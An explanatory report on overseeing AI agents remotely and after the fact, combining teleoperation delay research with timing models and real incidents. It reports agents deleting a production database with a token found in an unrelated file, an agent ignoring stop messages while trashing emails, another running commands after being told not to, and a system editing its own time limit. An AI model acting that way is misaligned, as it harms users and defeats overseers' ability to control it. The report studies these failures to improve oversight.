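# What Is Lost When AI Agents Are Overseen Remotely and Asynchronously

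## What does it mean to oversee an AI agent remotely and asynchronously?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a database. Unlike a chatbot that only replies to questions, an agent edits files, runs programs and sends messages on someone's behalf. It can make mistakes in any of these actions, so a person, called the overseer, has to watch for mistakes and correct them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that with today's products this job falls mostly to the user, who is trying to get work done at the same time.

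Oversight is remote when the overseer learns of the agent's actions only from what a screen displays, even if the overseer is sitting at the computer the agent is using. It is asynchronous when the overseer sees or judges actions some time after they happen, by which point the agent may have moved on. Decades ago, engineers working with undersea robots and spacecraft gave the name "supervisory control" to a similar arrangement, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a machine handles moment-to-moment control.

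### From action to correction

Kai Zhou, a software engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, once started a coding agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning (proposed code changes that someone normally reviews before they take effect). *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Zhou's team uses these overnight runs. The agent studies errors that an evaluation suite has flagged in the driving software, drafts a fix, runs experiments, and uses the evaluation score to guide its next attempt. Nobody approves the individual commands. A separate model, called a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look harmful.

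One command in such a night could do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into reports that its GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files. According to a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, reproduced in Willison (2026), the model would try to create a temporary folder by redefining HOME, the setting that tells programs where a user's personal folder is. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This happened mostly where users had given the agent full access and were running it without the usual protections. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous deletion commands outright, but the same accident could happen on a less guarded machine at one in the morning.

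The deletion *happens* in moments. The software that runs the agent *records* the command and its result in a log, which survives if it was stored outside the deleted folder. In the morning the screen *shows* the engineer three pull requests, which display only changed lines of code and not the loss of a folder elsewhere on the disk. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose secrets, with no sign of it in the finished code. The engineer *notices* the loss when trying to open a missing file or scrolling back through the log. To *understand* it, the engineer has to connect the missing files with one command among perhaps hundreds and work out that the command was meant to clear a temporary folder. To *correct* it at 8 a.m., the engineer has to restore a backup, if one exists, whereas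 at 1 a.m. refusing the command would have been enough.

Once a run has been recorded, oversight depends on the trace, which is the record of actions, tool results, stated reasoning, screenshots and summaries that reaches the overseer. An unopened log on a server does not help the person reading the pull requests.

### Distance in time and distance in context

Distance in time is the interval between an action and when the overseer can respond to it. In the overnight case it is about seven hours, mostly because the engineer was asleep, since the log was up to date within moments.

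Distance in context, or the context gap, is the difference between what an overseer needs to know to judge an action and what they actually know. The gap can arise because the trace omits something, or because the overseer lacks the background to understand what the trace contains. A person overseeing from a distance can therefore lose information, understanding or time to act, and a remedy for one of these losses may not help with the others.

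Either distance can occur alone. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe reviewers who were late but had all the necessary background. Their fieldwork covered a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. One agent's figures were within the permitted tolerance and would have passed. The team found only when they went back over its steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the true average. The team reviewed the run after it ended, but they knew the laboratory's rule and had a record of the procedure. Since this was a test, the delay did little harm.

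The same laboratory had a task in which the agent had to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg was planted or swinging, and the work could involve both Python and MATLAB. Python numbers the first item in a list zero and MATLAB numbers it one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting shifts every label by one frame. The code runs without errors and the plot looks plausible. Someone who did not know about the two conventions could watch the whole run live and see nothing wrong.

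Delegation itself widens the context gap. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Each instruction led to an average of around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. The overseer therefore starts the review knowing the goal but having made few of the decisions about how to reach it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of code-review software, in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

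Expertise seems to help when something goes wrong. Among Claude Code sessions that ran into errors or failed tests, 15% of those with an expert user still ended in success backed by hard evidence, compared with 4% of those with a novice. The size of this gap is uncertain because a model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, and experts may differ from novices in ways the comparison did not control for.

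### Noticing, understanding and anticipating

Research on pilots and other operators has a standard way to describe the human part of this chain, Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness. The theory divides situation awareness into three levels: noticing what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will follow. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to people who oversee long-running agents, and one of its examples illustrates all three levels.

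Suppose an agent preparing data for an analysis drops every incomplete record. An overseer at the first level notices that the number of records has fallen. At the second, the overseer understands that people with incomplete records may differ from the rest, so the analysis now describes a different population. At the third, the overseer foresees that every later average and chart will reflect the change, and steps in before anyone relies on the conclusion. Dropping the records may be reasonable, but Sun and colleagues argue that the user should still get to judge such a choice, and that the evidence for it is usually scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files.

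Delay and missing context affect these levels differently. A reviewer in the morning can notice the dropped records and understand their importance as well as anyone could have at midnight, but anticipation is much less useful by then because most of what the reviewer would have predicted has already happened. A live viewer without the background could still intervene in time but has no reason to think that anyone should.

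### Before, during and after the run

People can oversee an agent at several points. Before a run, they can steer it by limiting its access, revising its plan and supplying background. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers began their oversight this early, during configuration and planning. Steering at this stage involves no delay, but the overseer has to guess what might go wrong.

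During a run, an approval prompt halts the agent until the overseer accepts or rejects a proposed action. An overseer who takes an hour to answer loses only an hour of work, since the action has not yet happened. But the prompt may show one command without the forty that led to it, leaving the overseer with little context. With live monitoring, the overseer can follow the sequence as it develops, but the agent does not wait, and a harmful command may finish before the overseer has read it. Passi and Singh treat approvals as a part of live monitoring, but it helps to separate the two when considering delay.

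An overseer who reviews an agent's work afterwards can see the whole run and take as long as needed to read it. Passi and Singh call this post-hoc auditing and consider it the oversight practice that researchers, policymakers and companies discuss most. Overseers can use it to find out what happened and fix some of what went wrong. The fruit-fly error shows why checking only the final answer is not enough.

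For any of this to work, Passi and Singh set four conditions:

- *Knowledge*: the overseer has a realistic idea of what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and what its controls change.
- *Observation*: the overseer can see and interpret the intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use as well as the result. A complete log may not be enough. In one study they cite, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents.
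- *Control*: the overseer can direct the agent, for instance by restricting its data or forbidding certain actions. Restrictions can fail. When experiments by Sakana AI's "AI Scientist" ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.
- *Timely intervention*: the overseer can pause, redirect, roll back or shut down the agent before errors compound.

The fourth condition, intervention, depends on the other three, since a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Passi and Singh argue that builders nevertheless concentrate on intervention and, to a degree, control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to make than a usable account of what an agent has done. They base this on the systems they have observed and do not quantify it. Even if the engineer who slept through the deletion had met the first three conditions, with expert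 knowledge, a good log and careful settings from the evening before, they could not have intervened while asleep.

### How people oversee agents now

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the most detailed public picture of how people use AI agents. It draws on millions of interactions, and its basic unit is the turn. A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat.

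Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this share exceeded 40%. Interruptions also became more frequent with experience, rising from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift in strategy from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

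That reading is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of how often people catch harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some stopped it because they already had what they needed. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input however closely the user is watching. The figures come from one product, used overwhelmingly for programming, and Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories.

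Newer figures suggest that agents are running for longer with fewer checks by people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and announced a switch to automated approval by default on most individual and team plans. At OpenAI, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median employee had the company's Codex agent running for 2.5 hours on a day in June. Employees at the 99th percentile accumulated about 71 hours of agent work per day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock, which nobody watches live. Johnston and colleagues stress that OpenAI's staff are far heavier users than the public.

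In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 57% reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed, but only 20% reported logging or auditing its actions. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. In the survey that Kerner reported, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.

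Sources disagree about how much live attention an agent needs. Mitchell and colleagues hold that people must assess an agent's conduct while it runs, because reviewing outputs misses errors and no test beforehand can cover every sequence of actions. Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action and asks instead that they be able to intervene when it matters. An agent that runs overnight while its engineer sleeps meets neither standard unless something wakes the engineer.

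### Whether, how soon, and whether it can be undone

Three measures describe how well an overseer handles a harmful action: whether they catch it, how soon, and whether anyone can still undo it. The last depends on the intervention window, the time between the first visible sign of the action and the moment its harm can no longer be undone. For the deleted folder, a backup keeps the window open for days, but without one the window may close when the command finishes. An approval prompt opens the window before the action happens.

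How quickly an overseer notices a mistake does not by itself determine whether it can still be corrected. The biologists caught the fruit-fly shortcut late but could run the analysis again. An overseer who spots a confidential email a minute after the agent has sent it is too late to stop it. Anthropic's February study classed only 0.8% of agent actions as irreversible, giving an email to a customer as its example. At that rate, a run of 500 actions would contain about four irreversible ones, although the average covers very different kinds of work and many such emails are what the user wanted.

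## What does a time delay do to a person controlling a remote machine?

In 1963 Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published an experiment on how people control a robot arm when the picture they see is out of date. This mattered for space exploration because a signal sent through a relay satellite takes five to six seconds to reach the Moon and return. Latency is the delay between a command and its effect, or between an event and the operator seeing it. The round trip is the sum of these two delays.

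Their arm was very simple. It moved in two directions across a surface and could open and close its jaws. The operator had a clear view of it and had to grasp a small block, with a delay of 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. Nobody told the operators how to cope with the delay, yet they settled on the same method. They made one movement, stopped until they could see where the arm had ended up, and then made the next. Ferrell, who published a fuller study in 1965, found that operators used this move-and-wait strategy so consistently that a formula could predict how long a task would take. In essence it is:

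T = T₀ + N × (R + D)

T is the completion time with the delay, and T₀ is the time the same person needs without it. N is the number of times the operator stops to wait for feedback. R is the operator's reaction time, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 seconds, and D is the round-trip delay.

Suppose a task takes 10 seconds without a delay and needs five waits with one. With a three-second delay, it takes 10 + 5 × (0.2 + 3), or 26 seconds. Five more waits would add another 16 seconds. More exacting tasks need more waits. Ferrell found that the number of waits rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the distance to be moved and the error allowed at the end.

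### What the waiting costs

Ferrell's arm was rudimentary, so it was unclear whether the formula would hold for a more realistic one. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested this at MIT with an arm that had six degrees of freedom and copied the movements of the operator's arm and hand. To delay the camera picture by 3.5 seconds, Black recorded it on one video recorder and ran the tape to a second, which played it back. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate with a hole in it over a peg. They completed 360 trials, half with the delay.

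All three students adopted move-and-wait without instruction. Their tasks took roughly ten times as long with the delay as without it, and completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits. The delay affected large movements across the table least, since the students could make them in one or two bold moves. It affected the final positioning most, because that took many small moves with a wait after each. For the plate, the size of the hole made little difference without the delay, but the smaller hole was clearly harder with it.

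The delay also made it harder for the students to judge depth, which television shows poorly. Without a delay, they had learned to compensate by moving the peg quickly back and forth around the hole until it looked right. With a picture 3.5 seconds old they could not do this, and they often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it. Waiting was awkward because they had to hold the control still, and even their breathing could make it drift. Sometimes they pressed the jaws so hard against the table that the arm could not move sideways, and they went through several rounds of moving and waiting before they realised.

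Black's times cover only successful attempts. When a student disturbed the objects so much that the task changed, Black stopped the trial and had the student repeat it later. The study therefore measures how much a delay slows people down when mistakes can be undone, but it doesn't estimate the damage from irreversible mistakes.

Other experiments have found the same linear relation. *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays* (Pennington, 1983) describes a NASA simulation in which four people guided a probe into holes on a board with delays of up to two seconds. They began to move and wait when the delay was only a quarter of a second. Completion time rose linearly with the delay, while the accuracy of alignment did not change. Pennington had told them that accuracy mattered more than speed, so they were free to take longer to stay accurate. A small arrow on the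 screen confirmed at once that the computer had received a command, and the participants found it most useful at the longer delays. *Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay on robot movement time* (Hoffmann and Drury, 2019) discusses a 2018 experiment by Scholcover and Gillan that found a linear effect in steering a simple robot.

### Why continuous control breaks down

Before Ferrell's work, engineers doubted that anyone could operate a remote arm by hand with a time delay. According to Whitney's *State Space Models of Remote Manipulation Tasks* (1968), they feared that a delay would destabilize the loop between operator and machine, in which the operator sees an error, corrects it and sees the result.

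An operator is moving a robotic arm towards a target 10 centimetres to its right, at 5 centimetres per second, while watching video that is three seconds old. The arm reaches the target after two seconds, but the operator doesn't see this until second five, when the arm is 15 centimetres too far to the right. The operator then reverses the arm at the same speed. It passes the target again at second eight, but the operator doesn't see this until second eleven, when the arm is 15 centimetres too far to the left. The arm will keep swinging back and forth for as long as the operator waits to see it reach the target before reversing it.

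Slowing down near the target helps up to a point. If the operator corrects at a speed proportional to the error on the screen, the swings die out only when the constant of proportionality times the delay is below π/2 (about 1.57), a standard result in control theory. With a three-second delay, correcting at a rate of more than about half the visible error per second therefore makes each swing larger than the last.

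Whitney describes two solutions. In the first, called move-and-wait, the operator periodically releases the control and lets the arm come to rest, which breaks the loop. In the second, the operator keeps moving, but so slowly that the arm covers only a harmless distance during one delay. In the example above, a speed of half a centimetre per second would reduce the overshoot to 1.5 centimetres, but the arm's first approach to the target would take 20 seconds instead of two.

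People do sometimes fall into the unstable pattern. *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967) reports one case, in which a newcomer tried to steer a sluggish simulated block with a delay of 3.2 seconds. The regular participants also tried to steer continuously at first, but changed to move-and-wait after some practice.

At much shorter delays, people tend not to stop and wait, and one result is that they make more errors. MacKenzie and Ware (1993), in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, measured this with an ordinary computer mouse. They used Fitts's law, a well-established rule that the time to reach a target grows with an index of difficulty. In their version, the index for a target of width W at distance A is log₂(A/W + 1), in bits. A target three widths away has a difficulty of 2 bits, and one 63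 widths away has 6 bits.

Eight people each moved a cursor to targets more than a thousand times, at three distances and with four target widths. The cursor lagged behind the mouse by 8.3, 25, 75 or 225 milliseconds, the shortest lag being as close to zero as the equipment allowed. Average movement time rose from 911 milliseconds at the shortest lag to 1,493 at the longest, and the share of missed targets rose from 3.6% to 11.3%. The effect was already measurable at 75 milliseconds.

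MacKenzie and Ware then compared two ways of adding lag to Fitts's law. If lag simply added a fixed amount of time to every movement, the equation accounted for 89.8% of the variation in movement times. If lag multiplied the difficulty, the figure was 93.5%. With rounded coefficients, the better equation is:

movement time = 230 + (169 + lag) × difficulty

Times are in milliseconds. At a lag of 225 milliseconds, the equation adds 0.45 seconds to a 2-bit movement and 1.35 seconds to a 6-bit one. In MacKenzie and Ware's explanation, a person reaches a target through a series of smaller movements, each of which reduces the remaining distance, and lag slows each one.

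Ferrell's formula has much the same structure, although his delays were more than ten times as long. In both cases, the operator waits out the delay at each correction rather than once per task. A few seconds of latency may therefore matter little to someone who gets it right with one command, but a great deal to someone who needs trial and error to find the right result.

### When the task sets the pace

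In most of these experiments the operators could take as long as they liked. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, Korte, Nair and colleagues (2014) examined what happens when operators cannot. They were interested in telesurgery, in which a surgeon operates on a distant patient through a robot, but they used an industrial arm and no patient. Twelve men guided the tip of the arm through eight small gates arranged in a square, with delays of 0 to 2.5 seconds in half-second steps. Korte and colleagues measured how far the tip strayed from the ideal path.

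At first, participants had no time limit. Once the added delay reached 1.5 seconds, they generally began to pause to let the picture catch up. Their completion times kept rising with the delay, but their errors levelled off or fell. Like Pennington's participants, they were trading speed for accuracy.

Korte and colleagues then removed this option by giving participants 90 seconds for the whole course, with a beep and an on-screen signal to show when to pass each gate. Under the time limit, errors kept growing as the delay increased. Some novices went back to pausing, which kept them accurate but made them overrun the limit. Among participants with experience of remote control or three-dimensional video games, errors were significantly larger at delays of 1.5 seconds and above than at 1 second and below.

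The increase was modest, however. The experienced group's average error was at most about 15% above its level with no added delay, and the differences were not statistically significant when Korte and colleagues pooled all the participants. They conclude that performance starts to break down at a delay between 1.5 and 2 seconds. That range probably does not apply to other tasks, since Pennington's participants began to pause at a quarter of a second. Korte's video link also had a delay of 0.25 to 0.5 seconds, so even the "zero" condition included some delay.

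The direction of the result matters more here than the exact threshold. Move-and-wait works only if the situation stays the same while the operator waits. Sheridan and Ferrell's block and Black's pegs and plates stayed in place while the operator looked at an old picture of them, but a patient's condition may change during the delay. Korte and colleagues point out that even half a second could be a problem if the patient starts to bleed, because blood fills the surgeon's working area and everything else has to stop until someone clears it. With AI agents, an approval prompt is a form of move-and-wait, whereas live monitoring is closer to the paced task.

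An operator can also do a slow, stationary task despite gaps in what they see. In McCandlish's experiment, three people, including McCandlish, used a pair of simulated fingers on a computer screen to pick up a block and put it in a hole. In half of the runs they could watch throughout, and in the others the screen lit up for only 0.6 seconds at intervals of 4.3 seconds. McCandlish had asked them to use as few commands as possible and not to hurry.

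With intermittent vision, everyone could still do the task, but runs took between 18% and 44% longer across all the conditions. The number of commands rose by only about 4% with the lightest block, but by up to 24% with the most sluggish one. McCandlish concluded that intermittent vision did not seem to impair performance, which is a stronger claim than these results support, and suggested that several operators might share one video channel. In a follow-up, McCandlish replaced the moving glimpses with still pictures. Two of three participants did about as well with them. The third was slower, but had done all the still-picture runs first and may have lacked practice.

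These brief glimpses were enough largely because little could happen between them. The fingers could move only about an inch from one view to the next, and the block did not move on its own unless someone dropped it or knocked it over.

### From controlling to supervising

A fixed-wing aircraft keeps moving while its remote pilot waits for a picture. Hobbs's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* gives typical delays. A command sent through a nearby ground antenna takes around 100 milliseconds to reach the aircraft, mostly because of signal processing at either end. A similar delay on the way back makes a round trip of about 200 milliseconds, which a pilot can notice. Through a satellite, the round trip can take 1,000 milliseconds or more, during which an aircraft flying at 360 kilometres per hour covers at least 100 metres.

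Delays of less than 100 milliseconds can affect tasks in which a person tracks a moving target. An aircraft that needed constant steering from its pilot to stay stable would therefore be hard to fly by satellite, and it could not survive a break in the link. Hobbs explains that this is why virtually all remotely piloted aircraft carry some automation. Onboard computers make the rapid corrections because their commands have no radio delay. The pilot tells the aircraft what to do, for example to level off at a certain altitude or enter a holding pattern, and checks that it does so. This arrangement, called supervisory control, has its own effects on the person supervising.

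McCandlish had tried a small version of this arrangement in the 1960s. The simulated fingers could carry out three routines by themselves: gripping and lifting the block, searching for the hole, and lowering and releasing the block. With a delay of 12.8 seconds, two operators needed about a third fewer commands when they used all three routines. Both found the task much easier, but neither became clearly faster, and one took longer on average (286 seconds instead of 230). They still had to judge distances, choose when to start each routine, and wait to see whether it had worked. They also wanted an occasional picture while a routine was running, to reassure themselves that it was doing the right thing.

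Delay still affects tasks that automation does not handle, such as talking to air traffic control. On many remotely piloted aircraft, the pilot's radio calls also travel through the aircraft. One pilot told Hobbs and colleagues about waiting for a gap in busy radio traffic and then talking over someone else, because the satellite delay meant the gap had closed by the time the call went out.

Sometimes the link fails altogether, and the pilot cannot know how long the delay will last. The aircraft keeps following the last command it received. If a timer runs out before the link returns, it begins a procedure the pilot programmed in advance, such as climbing to regain the signal or flying to a set position. Like someone configuring an AI agent before an overnight run, the pilot has to decide beforehand what the machine should do when nobody can reach it. The right procedure changes as the aircraft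 moves, so the pilot may have to update it as often as every ten minutes. In one flight that a pilot described, the crew set a valid procedure at the start and never revised it. Later in the flight, it would have sent the aircraft into terrain on the way to its next waypoint if the link had failed. The link held, and the crew found the mistake when they handed over to the next team.

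## When does an overseer's response come too late?

The aircraft crew found their outdated procedure before they needed it. An overseer of an AI agent may have hours to find a mistake or only a few seconds.

### The time budget

Six things have to happen before an overseer can stop a harmful action. Suppose someone is watching a coding agent live when it starts to delete the wrong files. The times below are invented but plausible for an alert person at the keyboard.

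| Step | What has to happen | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | The deletion gets from the log to the overseer's screen | 2 |
| Notice | The overseer sees it | 5 |
| Understand | The overseer realises that these are the wrong files | 10 |
| Decide | The overseer concludes that the agent has to stop | 5 |
| Send | The overseer finds and uses the stop control | 3 |
| Halt | The software ends the command | 5 |

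The response takes 30 seconds in all, and it comes in time only if the intervention window is longer than that. Here the overseer spends 20 of those seconds thinking, so a faster stop control would help only a little.

Most overseers are not watching live, however, and the largest item in their budget is the wait until they next look. A simple model shows how much this matters. An overseer looks at the agent every R seconds, and the first sign of harm appears at a random moment between two looks. The harm becomes permanent W seconds after that sign. Once the overseer looks, the remaining steps take D seconds, up to and including the halt. (R and D have different meanings here from those in Ferrell's formula.)

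The wait for the next look can be anything from 0 to R seconds, and every value is equally likely. The overseer succeeds if the wait plus D is no longer than W, so the wait can be at most W − D. The share of waits that are short enough is:

chance of stopping the harm = (W − D) / R

This holds when W is between D and R + D. If W is shorter than D, the chance is zero, because even an overseer who looked at the right moment would be too slow. If W is longer than R + D, the overseer always has enough time.

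| Situation | Time between looks (R) | Window (W) | Response (D) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-second deletion, instant response | 30 minutes | 9 seconds | 0 | 0.5% |
| The same deletion, with frequent looks | 30 seconds | 9 seconds | 5 seconds | 13% |
| Deletion script that runs for 103 seconds | 2 minutes | 103 seconds | 30 seconds | 61% |
| Deletion that can be undone for 48 hours, over a weekend | 63 hours | 48 hours | 1 hour | 75% |
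| The same deletion, with daily looks | 24 hours | 48 hours | 1 hour | 100% |

The model is only an illustration, and it overstates the overseer's chance of responding in time. It assumes that the overseer recognises the harm at the first look, which people often fail to do, and that the looks come at regular intervals. If they come at random, an average of R seconds apart, the chance falls to 1 − e^(−(W − D)/R). When W − D equals R, the overseer would catch every case with regular looks but only 63% with random ones.

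Many harms also build up gradually, so a late response can still prevent some of the damage. A script that deletes 48,000 files in 103 seconds removes about 470 per second. It would delete about 14,000 files before the 30-second response in the first table stopped it. If the overseer looked once a minute and then needed 30 seconds to respond, the script would delete about 28,000 files on average and 42,000 at worst.

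### Two deletions that nobody saw in time

The nine-second and 103-second examples come from real incidents. The first happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in detail the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Railway did not require confirmation, and the agent's single request deleted the live customer database and its backups within nine seconds.

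Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick by ordinary standards but almost 70 times as long as the deletion took. As in Korte and colleagues' timed robot course, the operator did not control the pace. Someone watching live might have had an earlier warning when the agent took a token from a file unrelated to its task, but nobody could cancel the request once it was sent.

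More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It eventually did, and *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the recovery took two days. In the meantime, Crane had restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, customers arrived to pick up cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The intervention window for recovering the data therefore lasted days, although nobody at PocketOS knew that at the time, but the window for preventing Saturday's disruption closed almost at once.

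The speed of the loss depended on the route the agent used. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that a customer who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, while the API, the interface through which programs send requests, deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API, so an agent can no longer wipe out data "in a single round-trip" (Railway, 2026). The change lengthened the overseer's window to respond from nine seconds to two days, but did not make the response any faster.

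In the second incident, a developer reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had erased 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The evidence is weaker here. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats the story as an allegation and traces it to a Reddit post that no longer exists. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, cautions that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

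According to the developer, as Antipov relates it, the task was to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script could not do this, so the agent wrote a replacement that first deleted the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The new script followed them into the live project and deleted the files it found there. It also damaged the project's version history, and the developer had not kept an up-to-date copy on another server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes that history as unrecoverable.

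The agent didn't clearly warn the developer that it had broken something until the script had finished. The script ran for 103 seconds, and the response described above takes 30, so the developer could have stopped it partway through if the warning had come earlier.

Watching the script's log might not have helped much either. It recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were files in the old copy that the agent was supposed to remove. An overseer would have had to tell the wrong deletions from the right ones at around 500 a second.

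### When the stop command does not work

In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, without asking her. She had told the agent, OpenClaw, which she could message from her phone, to sort through the inbox and to confirm before acting. Willison describes a screenshot from Yue's post in which she asks at 6:00 p.m. what is going on. The agent keeps issuing commands, including one it labelled a "nuclear option" that would put nearly everything older than 15 February in the trash.

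Yue noticed the deletions while they were happening and sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it kept deleting emails. She had to run to the Mac mini running the agent, and the deletions ended only when she had killed all the processes there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Mail services often keep trashed messages for a while, so some of the emails may have been recoverable.

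The first four steps of Yue's response went well, but the fifth failed. An earlier alert would only have given her more time to send messages, which had no effect on the agent. She needed a way to stop it from where she was. She was close enough to run to the computer, but if she had been in an office across town, she might have lost the whole inbox. At PocketOS, even a perfect stop control would not have helped Crane, because the agent had already finished.

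A typed "stop" is a weak control because it works only if the model reads it and obeys. Killing the process works even if the model ignores its instructions. Crane mentions another example, from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in how the product enforced such limits.

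OpenAI has published time limits for several parts of its response. In August 2026 it introduced new monitoring software for its training runs and evaluations. The software inspects a model's activity at every token (one of the small pieces of text that a model produces in sequence) and passes possible problems to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the run (Fortune, 2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI added that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

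If all three limits apply to the same event, up to an hour and 35 seconds can pass between detection and halt. The halt takes less than 1% of that time, and the rest goes on getting the alert to people and letting them judge it. An hour may be quick enough to interrupt a training run that is slowly going wrong, but neither an hour nor 35 seconds would have been quick enough to save PocketOS's database. A script as fast as the September one could delete about 16,000 files in 35 seconds. The only protection against harms this fast is something that acts before a person can, such as an automatic check or a delay built into the action.

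### Errors that spread through a run

Many mistakes do no immediate damage. For example, an agent might misread a web page or make a wrong assumption in its plan, and keep running. An overseer then has much longer to step in, but the agent may be building on the mistake in the meantime.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced such errors through 95 failed runs from two public datasets, in which teams of AI agents were answering questions or writing programs. For each run, an AI model read the complete record, identified the earliest error that led to the failure, and followed that error to the point where the failure became visible.

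In the larger dataset, which supplied 88 of the 95 runs, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the wrong information and used it again. For example, one agent might put a mistaken belief from its notes into a message to a second agent, which would then act on it. Wang and colleagues also cite an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which the first error usually came early and its symptoms much later.

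These proportions would put the error at about 11:15 p.m. and the visible failure at about 4 a.m. in Nuro's overnight run, which lasted from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. The agent could build on the error for nearly five hours before anything looked wrong. This is a rough illustration, since the runs in the study were much shorter, often only 10 to 30 steps.

An attentive reader of the record could often have found the error sooner. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against it before the failure, and in 32 of these the evidence was already there when the error first occurred. The agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. By the definition used here, the intervention window opens when the first piece of evidence appears, which may be hours before the failure.

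An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but the response never fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. Restoring a saved state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would have repeated it.

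Wang and colleagues' findings suggest why repairs take more work when they are delayed, though the study did not measure that work. An overseer who finds a wrong assumption soon after it enters the run can correct it and redo a step or two. An overseer who finds it at the end has to work out which later steps relied on it, and most of them may have.

No one has checked the AI model's judgments in the study against a second human reading, although the model placed the error within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the runs that had such labels. The recorded runs involved no human overseers, so they can't show how a person would have responded. Almost none of the runs changed anything outside the agents' own workspace, so the study provides little evidence about emails already sent or payments already made.

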